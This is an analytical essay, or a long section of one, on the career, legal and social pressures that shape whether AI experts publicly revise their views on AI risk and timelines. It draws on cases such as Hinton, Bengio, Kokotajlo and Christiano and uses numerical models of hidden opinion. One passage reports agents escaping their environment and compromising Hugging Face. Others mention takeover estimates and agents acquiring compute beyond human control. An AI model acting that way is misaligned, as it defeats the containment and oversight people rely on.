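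In 2023 the US National Labor Relations Board severely restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. According to IT Brew, the decision does not apply to supervisors. It may therefore not protect senior experts, who often supervise others.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that coworkers who watch such a dispute may draw conclusions about whether to speak up, even if nobody establishes the reason for the dismissal.

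### The antitrust suit

Company leaders who become more worried about AI may face another legal risk if they publicly support slowing its development. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that such support from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

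Antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals because customers lose when companies stop competing. If every bakery in a town agrees to close at noon, nobody can buy bread in the afternoon. But each baker may also decide independently to close at noon because they are tired. Similarly, several AI executives could independently conclude that development is too fast, and their statements would sound much the same as if they had coordinated them.

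The suit makes it riskier for an executive to switch to favouring a slowdown, because doing so might give a plaintiff evidence. An executive who decides that AI is safe and should go faster does not face that risk. A scientist who states only a probability of catastrophe is in much less danger, since an estimate isn't a proposal to hold back products. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

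Securities law may have the opposite effect. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important risks, and Nolan notes that for Anthropic and OpenAI these may include existential ones. An executive who privately fears a catastrophe could get into legal trouble by telling investors there is no danger.

### Safety funders, colleagues and friends

Researchers who work on preventing an AI catastrophe could lose funding if they say publicly that they have become less worried. Suppose a project would reduce the risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20%, the project removes two percentage points, but if the risk is 1%, it removes only 0.1. A researcher who publicly lowers their estimate from 20% to 1% is therefore telling the funder that the project is worth a twentieth of what the grant application implied. A fair-minded funder might then spend the money elsewhere without wanting to punish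 the researcher.

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety has come from one organisation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. A researcher who loses its support may have few other funders to apply to.

In 2023, however, the same funder offered $225,000 in contest prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One winning essay argued that a much-feared form of AI deception was less than 1% likely to arise by default. The contest is good evidence that a funder can reward scepticism, but awarding a one-off prize for an argument is different from continuing to pay someone who no longer believes in the project.

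Jobs at safety organisations create a similar problem. A campaigner who concludes that the danger is small can't easily go on campaigning. Safety researchers have a well-paid alternative, because AI companies also hire them, but taking such a job might make it look as if they changed their view for the money.

Friendships may be harder to replace. In a small field, the same few people can be a researcher's coauthors, referees and friends. Online comments about Kokotajlo's case show some of the ways such a community expresses approval and blame. One reader offered to try to raise money to replace a substantial part of the equity he had risked. Another commenter argued that people who had signed non-disparagement agreements with major AI companies should probably not lead AI safety organisations. These were individual opinions about ties to AI companies, not about people who had become less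 worried about AI risk. Still, a researcher who reads them could reasonably wonder what the community would think of someone who came to agree with the companies.

The pressures on people worried about AI risk are much less documented than OpenAI's contracts. They may be weaker or may just leave fewer traces. A company has to write down a non-disparagement clause to enforce it, but a funder can decline to renew a grant, and acquaintances can stop inviting someone to dinner, without giving a reason.

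### Commentators and their subscribers

Writers who depend on subscriptions plausibly face financial pressure not to revise views their readers share, though this incentive has not been measured. A hypothetical newsletter might have 5,000 subscribers who each pay $100 a year, mostly because they share the author's fear of AI. If the author became less worried and a fifth of them cancelled, the author would lose $100,000 a year. A writer whose readers enjoy mockery of "doomers" would run the same risk by becoming more worried. New subscribers might make up the loss, but probably not at once.

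Politics can make it more uncomfortable to revise a view publicly. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (September 2026), the journalist Carl Franzen argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. Franzen votes Democrat but shared President Trump's view that people should not overreact to fears of AI doom, and he added that reaching the same conclusion as Trump on extinction "should not be mistaken for agreement". Franzen was not announcing a change of mind, but someone who was would also have to explain sharing a conclusion with people they oppose. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, a Pentagon official also dismissed the extinction warnings that month, as did the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who nonetheless considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks.

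Personal ties can make any revision look suspect. In Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, the columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic and says he does not consult him about columns. Disclosure lets readers judge for themselves. But if a writer in this position became more favourable to the company, some readers would attribute the change to the relationship whatever the evidence. A writer who foresaw this might hesitate to revise his views publicly.

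Some commentators try to avoid aligning with one side, so that changing their minds won't look like a betrayal. Derek Thompson, who writes a newsletter, says he wants readers to hear from all the "teams" in the AI debate. He published an interview with an investor who thinks AI is an economic bubble, then told readers that Anthropic's annualized revenue had more than doubled in about three months, which he considered strong evidence against that view. Subscribers who pay to read a range of opinions have less reason to leave when the author changes his mind.

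### When revision pays

Speaking out can also bring money, jobs and influence. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026 while warning that superintelligence without better alignment would probably lead to a permanent loss of control. These careers show that people can voice worry publicly and still have good jobs. They don't show that changing their views got them those jobs, because some of them had been worried for years.

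Coxon was rewarded with attention when his resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days. Leike's drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's drew about 1 million when he left Anthropic in February 2026 with a similar warning. Lichtenberg (2026), who reports these figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had since turned against AI data centres. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, was far more eminent than Coxon, so fame alone doesn't explain who attracts the most attention.

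Coxon may also have influenced policy. Senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill largely because of his resignation, according to anonymous sources whom LaCasse cites in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Experts can't plan on the reward for a public post, because it varies a hundredfold between similar posts. The cost of leaving is more predictable, because researchers know their salary and vesting date. Those who expect to be ignored may therefore stay quiet, and those who want to be heard have a reason to make their announcements as dramatic as possible. A researcher whose estimate has moved from 10% to 7%, or from 7% to 10%, gives a newspaper very little to report.

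## Experts who changed their position on AI risk, and what followed

Small revisions rarely leave a record. The ones people remember were large, and several of the best known came within a few months of each other in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4.

### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun. In 2015 The New Yorker quoted him as saying that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that he had left Google and no longer thought such AI was 30 to 50 years away. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". He said he had left to discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on Google. He was 75 and had sold a company to Google ten years earlier, so he could afford to leave.

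One of Hinton's reasons for worrying more did not depend on when advanced AI would arrive. Bengio summarises it from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. The argument is that people share knowledge by speaking, at about 39 bits (roughly five typed characters) a second, while copies of a digital model can share what each has learned many orders of magnitude faster. A machine that only matched the principles of human intelligence would therefore soon surpass people.

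In October 2024 Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks from the 1980s. The prize was hardly a reward for Hinton's warnings, but they evidently did not stop him from winning.

Bengio has described his own change of mind in more detail. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of superhuman AI. He followed the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good course, because the danger seemed far off. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and was reassured to find some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more. He had also spent over two years on a method that might give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked, so he had private reasons to think they could acquire it. In the spring of 2023 he signed an open letter asking for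 more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Once Bengio's AI timeline shortened, he could no longer leave the problem to a later generation. The case for worrying had changed little since 2019.

He found the change painful because it threatened his self-image. He writes that most people want to believe their work does good and will dismiss the thought that it may have contributed to something terrible. He says that before 2023 he too was "somehow looking the other way".

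Bengio also could not control how others told his story. On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built a career and identity around doing something useful. He was asking whether to redirect his research, and had not despaired of it.

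His career did not suffer in any obvious way. He went on to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI. Later that year his citations on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, passed one million. We can't tell from that total whether changing his position led to fewer citations than he would otherwise have had, because citations have risen across a field that has grown enormously.

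Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had firmly dismissed language models. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3's answers to nonsensical questions were "cluelessly clueless". A year later he said on a podcast that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and called the experience traumatic. He was a professor at Indiana University in his late seventies, with little career left to risk, but he described losing an understanding of the human mind that he had spent his life developing.

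People outside the field can have less to lose by revising their views. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who had no AI research of his own to disown, had been sceptical that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He explained in the online magazine Persuasion why he had come to take the danger seriously. His essay *Delegation and Destruction* attributes the danger to the authority that people will hand over to AI systems.

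### A forecast that moved both ways

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project revise their forecasts every few months. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI takes over programming at AI companies early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year can come before their median. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, but put 10% on earlier years and 70% on later ones, so their median would fall well after 2027.

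The project's later forecasts mostly concern two milestones on the way to superintelligence. An AI company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. The forecasts moved as follows:

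| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
| About the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Timelines slightly shorter; Kokotajlo gives the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

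The authors lengthened their timelines during 2025. In February 2026, they also graded their own predictions for that year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the leap to superintelligence lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 and 33 months become 32 and 51, so the leap would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. By July, with more data, the authors thought the pace had been nearer 75%.

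By then they had begun to shorten their timelines again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* restated their promise to update "in both directions". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only a small change, but felt more confident because they had found a better way to forecast automated coding. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers at AI companies, rather than rely on the length of the tasks AI could complete.

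Forecasters who use evidence well should revise their forecasts in both directions. If Kokotajlo had known at the end of 2025 that he would probably shorten his forecast by April, he should have shortened it immediately, so his next revision should always be hard to predict. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction has probably been changing the forecast too little each time. If both directions were equally likely, six revisions in a row would go the same way only about 3% of the time.

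Several forecasters have noticed this pattern in themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR expresses an AI model's ability as a "time horizon". A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert five hours. On 14 January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

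Her forecast had assumed that time horizons would double roughly every five months. But the estimated time horizon rose from five hours to 12 between two models released two and a half months apart, which implies doubling every two months. The estimate for the new model was very rough, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, but on 5 March Cotra concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative. She said so in a post, Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She had waited less than two months to revise her forecast, and METR, her employer, had no reason to object because its own measurements had prompted the revision.

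Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, admitted a more comfortable error in October. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his forecasts with 18 months of results and found that he had underestimated progress, though his forecasts were better than most. He judged that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Such an admission can improve a reputation, because Todd's critics had accused him of overestimating progress and he had underestimated it.

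### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI was improving, after months of access to the company's staff and internal data. Many experts publicly revised their views in response. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR combined the results of many tests into one score for each model. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year, and after October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI helping with the research.

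If so, AI could soon speed up its own improvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion when it compounds quickly enough to produce superintelligence.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's two figures to estimate how much AI alone had sped up progress. If progress is running at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Bengio's 2023 range for human-level AI had begun in 2028, leaving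 at most a 10% chance that it would arrive before then.

They used several methods to reach 2027. Extending the recent trend in AI research skill gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending what staff said about their own productivity gave mid-2028. But nearly all the methods used the METR report or the company's own figures, so they could all be wrong together. METR's estimate of 1.9 was also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the tests were. At 1.1, the same calculation implies that AI had raised the pace of progress by only 8%, which would have been little reason to revise anything.

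The authors published within five days, warned that they might have made errors, and said they could not yet explain convincingly why their model had failed. Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger. He might have claimed vindication instead, because the new forecast brought him back to the year in his famous title.

#### Dwarkesh Patel

Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expected it by 2030, and thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even a couple of months.

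Patel's reasons included METR's report and figures from the companies. Anthropic had reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But Patel wrote that he had been changing his mind for three months, and he gave the most space to mathematics. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, a model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award, in 88 hours.

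Patel acknowledged the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. He replied that this limitation matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method trains better models. Trying thousands of ideas and keeping those that work would be a dull way to do mathematics but could be a very productive way to improve AI.

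Patel answered some of his readers' many objections in an episode on 24 November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader had asked whether he had "a real job" in which he used AI every day. Patel replied that for a year and a half he had been among the main people arguing that AI's weakness at basic learning made it less productive. He still believed that. But he had concluded that AI could transform AI research despite this weakness, so he could change his forecast without taking back his best-known argument. Three days later he published a debate between Kokotajlo and a researcher who expected much slower progress. Patel's change of mind gave him material for at least two more episodes, a benefit few employees would get from changing theirs.

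#### Paul Christiano

Judging by his earlier estimates, Christiano had mostly changed his timeline when he made his announcement on 16 November, though it sounded like a much darker view of AI. In April 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. That October he put the chance of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for capturing a star's energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

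In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a single year if development did not slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, those figures imply about a 30% chance of takeover once it arrives. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. The questions differ, so the comparison with 22% and 46% is rough. Still, Christiano seems to have become much more worried about the next year without becoming much more pessimistic about superintelligence itself.

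He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not as a member of OpenAI's board, and argued that AI companies should pause progress on their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Few directors say publicly that their own company should stop part of its core work. It is too soon to know whether he will face any negative consequences at OpenAI for saying so.

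#### Followers and critics

Christiano's interview soon influenced others. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had said the week before that he was shortening his timelines "again". In Häggström (2026), *Timelines are getting crazy short*, he wrote that the interview gave him further reason to do so, and that Christiano's standing gave the assessment considerable weight. This is a sensible way to learn from an expert, but it means that the two revisions are not independent. Treating Christiano, Häggström, Patel and the AI Futures Project as four separate signs that AI was accelerating would count some of the same evidence several times.

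In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards this leading to an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come faster even without more computing power, and METR's report covers that question less. Stating the size of each update made it harder to describe Davidson as having changed sides.

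The AI columnist Zvi Mowshowitz thought most of these people were late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he agreed with the direction of the revisions but wrote that many looked like "people fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He also worried that some were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

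If Mowshowitz is right about the delay, some people may have been waiting for a public shock to give them cover, as in Grenadier and colleagues' model. But a careful person could also have been waiting for better evidence, discounting the companies' claims and believing METR's because METR is independent. Patel, Cotra and Todd had also begun revising their views before the report appeared. The timing alone doesn't show who was waiting for cover and who was waiting for better evidence.

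The revisions also reached readers outside the field. Under the headline *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported for Defense One, a US defence news site, that experts thought superintelligence might arrive the next year.

### Revisions towards longer timelines and less worry

Experts have also revised their views in the other direction, usually with less attention. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, lengthened his AGI timeline in August 2025. He wrote on the online forum LessWrong, in ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have led to AI models with a time horizon of eight hours by that August.

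The large jumps he had considered plausible had not happened. Time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically, so progress was around 50% faster than usual. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, writing that most ways of getting there so soon now seemed to need a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. He also saw a reasonable case that the steady trend made automation by 2033 more likely, but he did not think it outweighed the disappointing news.

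Greenblatt had reasons to expect a friendly reception. He published the same analysis on the blog of his employer, Redwood Research, as *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. LessWrong readers, many of whom worry about AI, gave the post 170 points. That score measures how useful they found it more than whether they agreed, but at least one community that fears AI did not punish a researcher for saying AGI would take longer. However, Greenblatt still considered AI dangerous, so he was not disputing the community's cause.

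Given METR's findings in 2026, he seems to have revised his view in the wrong direction. The evidence he had at the time may still have justified the change.

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter *Beyond Imitation*, published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then reversed his position within about two weeks. On 22 November, in Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he said that he had become "less and less comfortable" with his earlier position and that people were updating too quickly.

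He pointed out that METR had studied only whether AI was speeding up AI research. People with long timelines often accept that it will, but doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else, because that might require data from the outside world that is slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about this, so it should not change their minds on it. Tadepalli found this bottleneck plausible but admitted he had not thought about it enough to argue for it. He also suspected that Anthropic's acceleration came partly from having more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause, but experiments use computing power too.

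Tadepalli had held the position so briefly that he had little to lose by dropping it. But he published his post when many better-known people were moving toward that position, a situation in which the herding models predict that a doubter will keep quiet.

Both men changed their minds about when AI would arrive, not about how dangerous it would be. Bengio is the clearest prominent example of someone becoming less worried about the danger itself. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. He credited LawZero's research on what he calls Scientist AI, a system designed to make honest predictions without goals of its own. This kind of revision is easier to announce than most, because Bengio said only that he now saw a possible solution, not that his warnings had been exaggerated. He also leads LawZero, which gives him a reason to sound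 hopeful and gives sceptics a reason to discount what he says.

None of these three concluded that the danger had never been real. It is hard to say whether fear of the consequences explains why the best-documented cases are so mild. The evidence from 2026 mostly pointed towards faster progress, so fewer people may have had reason to worry less.

### LeCun and others who kept their position

LeCun saw the same advances as Hinton and Bengio and did not change his mind. In 2023 he called the idea that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that language models learn to predict text and so lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. In his view, human-level AI will need a different design, which engineers can build with objectives and guardrails that keep it under control. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a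 desire to dominate. People want power, he says, because evolution made them social animals, and nobody needs to build that drive into a machine.

His actions suggest that he believes this. He set out his alternative design in a 2022 paper, before ChatGPT was released, and has worked on it since. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded a company to build it. He would be unlikely to spend several years on an alternative if he privately expected language models to reach human-level intelligence.

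LeCun's company also gives him a new reason not to change his mind, since its value depends on his being right about language models. He may be sincere now and still find it harder to revise his view later.

Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also expects a longer wait. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. In April 2025 Patel had introduced him as expecting it in 2045 or later, so he seems to have moved his forecast several years earlier while remaining the debate's sceptic. Both men agreed that society needed a workable plan whichever forecast proved right.

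Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, kept his position but had to work out his reasons for it. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, October 2026), he wrote that leading researchers in industry often surprised him by predicting that AI would soon be better than them at their jobs, and that he had not really known why he doubted it. After a week in San Francisco, he decided that they were extrapolating from AI's rapid gains in engineering. He expects AI to become superhuman at running the vast computer systems that train AI models, which should make experiments much easier, but he does not think this will make the models dramatically different in nature.

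LeCun, Erdil and Lambert have all given reasons that others can check against later events. Someone protecting an old reputation would have less incentive to do this.

### What these cases cannot show

Most of the people who publicly revised their views could do so without much risk to their careers. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter had secure reputations before 2023. Patel, Todd and Mowshowitz write for their own audiences, and the AI Futures Project exists to update forecasts. Greenblatt and Cotra work for organisations that study the evidence that changed their minds. None of them was a doctoral student whose supervisor held the opposite view, or a junior engineer at an AI company with unvested equity.

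Counting the experts who changed their minds but never said so could completely change how risky speaking out appears. Suppose 100 experts privately change their minds, of whom 20 are eminent and 80 are junior. Half of the eminent experts say so, but only 5% of the juniors do. Outsiders then see 14 converts, ten of them eminent. If one of the 14 suffers for it, speaking out appears to carry a 7% risk. The other 76 juniors may have kept quiet because they faced a 50% risk, which the 14 known cases would not show.

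A public statement also doesn't show when the speaker's private view changed. In September 2026, *ai 185 preference cascade* described people "finally" admitting that they thought AI might well kill everyone, first gradually and then in large numbers after Coxon resigned. In a preference cascade, people who already share a view start to voice it because others have. If that is what happened, many of the people who seemed to change their minds that autumn had become worried earlier, or had always been worried, and were now willing to say so.

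Less dramatic revisions are easy to miss because reporters don't cover them. In the comments under *q1 2026 timelines update*, for example, one forecaster corrected an earlier remark after thinking more carefully, moved to slightly longer timelines, and added that their views were not very stable. There may be hundreds of comments like this, and they could show that people who make forecasts as a hobby or a job face almost no penalty for small revisions.

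It is also hard to tell what any of these revisions caused. Hinton's Nobel Prize and Bengio's million citations came after they changed their minds but rested on decades of earlier work. The three Turing laureates are the closest thing to a comparison group, since they shared a prize and a field. Two changed their minds and the third did not, and all three have flourished. But we can't infer from three famous men how a revision affects an ordinary career, and they differ in much besides their views on AI risk. It is too early to judge the effects of the November 2026 revisions, which are only a few weeks old. Memon and colleagues needed five years of records to compare scientists' collaborations after a retraction.

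A proper comparison would match each expert who publicly changed position with one of similar age, rank and employer who made the same change privately and said nothing. Researchers could then see whether each kept their job, grants and coauthors. Finding the experts who said nothing would require a record of what experts believed before they decided whether to tell anyone.

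## How silence and publicity distort the visible range of opinion

When an expert privately changes position and says nothing, outsiders get a wrong picture of the field, because anyone counting opinions will count the old one. Announcing the change may distort the picture in the other direction, since reporters give more space to converts than to people whose views haven't changed.

Suppose that, of 100 experts, 30 have said publicly that they are worried about AI risk and 70 have said that they are not. After new evidence appears, 20 of the 70 become worried and 5 of the 30 stop worrying, so 45 are now worried. Only 5 of the 20 who became worried say so publicly, and only 1 of the 5 who stopped worrying does. Someone counting public positions would therefore find 34 worried experts (30 + 5 − 1) instead of 45.

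Suppose also that each of the six converts who speak gets ten times as much coverage as any other expert. The five who became worried then get as much coverage as 50 other experts, and the 29 others still on record as worried bring that side's total to 79. The other side has 65 experts plus one convert, who counts as ten, for a total of 75. Worried experts therefore get 79/154, or 51%, of the coverage.

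| | Worried | Not worried | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views before the evidence | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Private views afterwards | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| Public positions afterwards | 34 | 66 | 34% |
| Attention afterwards, in units of one ordinary expert | 79 | 75 | 51% |

The evidence changed 25 experts' minds and raised the number who were worried by 15. Public positions suggest a rise of only 4, because most of those who changed their minds kept quiet. News coverage suggests a rise of 21 points, because the few who spoke publicly dominated it.

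These two errors have opposite effects, but they cancel only by luck. In this example, they cancel if each convert gets about 5.8 times the normal coverage. At three times, worried voices would get too little of the attention (39%), and at twenty times they would get too much (60%).

The errors can also add up. Suppose only 1 of the 20 newly worried experts speaks, perhaps because the others work for AI companies, while 3 of the 5 newly reassured ones do. The public count of worried experts falls from 30 to 28, and if converts get ten times the coverage, worried experts' share of attention falls to 27%. Outsiders would conclude that experts were becoming less worried, even though the number of worried experts had risen by half.

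The same thing happens if the evidence is reassuring. If 70 of the 100 had started out worried, and evidence had reassured 20 of them and alarmed 5 of the other 30, then 55 would now be worried privately and 66 publicly. Worried voices would get 49% of the attention.

### How one disclosure can prompt others

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran sets out a theory of preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He uses a separate term, knowledge falsification, for misrepresenting what one believes to be true, which is closer to what an expert does when hiding a changed view on AI risk. An expert who stays quiet because a new view is still half-formed is doing neither.

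Kuran assumes that people differ in how many others must speak before they will. Of the 20 experts who became worried, five have spoken and 15 haven't. Suppose two of the 15 will speak once six others have, another once seven have, and so on up to the last, who needs 19. With five speakers, nobody else speaks. But if one of the two who needed six becomes slightly braver and needs only five, that expert becomes the sixth speaker. The other then becomes the seventh, which is enough for the expert who needed seven, and so on until all 20 have spoken.

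The public count of worried experts has jumped from 34 to 49, although nobody's private view has changed since the evidence came in. An outsider would look for a dramatic discovery to explain the jump and find only that one person had become slightly more willing to speak publicly. Kuran used the same reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

The count of worried experts is also now too high, since only 45 are worried. Four of the five who became less worried still haven't said so, and they will find it harder to speak now that everyone else seems to be growing more worried. When many experts honestly disclose shifts in one direction, visible opinion can therefore go from understating a view to overstating it.

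The warnings of September 2026 looked like such a wave. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes several made within days of one another by Coxon, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball. Ball wrote in a personal essay that AI agents might come to earn money and buy computing power beyond human control. Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers then backed Coxon under their own names.

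But Pachocki had already signed an open letter about the pace of AI in July, so he wasn't waiting for Coxon. The same event may also have alarmed all of them and prompted them to speak at about the same time. Axios mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its model development.

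Experts can also change their minds because others speak up. Häggström shortened his timelines partly because he respected Christiano's judgement. In Kuran's model, by contrast, people who speak up after others only reveal what they already thought. The two processes look alike from outside.

### What a list of signatures shows

Many AI company employees signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If every worker in an office privately thinks the boss's plan will fail, they learn nothing new about the plan from a show of hands, but each learns that they would not be alone in objecting.

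The letter had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The website of *Pacing the Frontier* later listed 1,171, and Nolan then counted more than 1,300. Early signatories may have encouraged others to sign, as in Kuran's model, or more people may simply have heard of the letter.

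The number of signatures is the minimum number of employees who were willing to endorse the text, but it doesn't show what share of employees agreed with it. Those who didn't sign include people who disagreed, people who never saw the text and people who feared their employer.

In this case, fear may also have led some people to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, signed the letter, and an Anthropic employee with doubts about it might have found it easier to sign than to explain why they hadn't.

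A signature also shows less about a person's views than the headlines imply. The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down, so someone who expects never to need a slowdown could sign as a precaution. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and vague wording attracts more signatories while making each signature less informative.

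Letters are an especially poor record of changes of mind. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A signatory could still agree with that sentence after lowering their estimate of the risk from 20% to 2%, or after raising it to 60%. Signatories who no longer agree are likely to stay on the list, because few people ask to have their names removed. If all 30 of the originally worried experts in the illustration had signed such a letter and the five outspoken converts had joined them, the list of 35 names would include five people who were no longer worried and leave out 15 experts who were.

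Experts who become less worried about AI risk may also have no open letter to sign. People usually write open letters to ask for change, and someone who thinks development can carry on as it is has little reason to write one.

### What reporters quote

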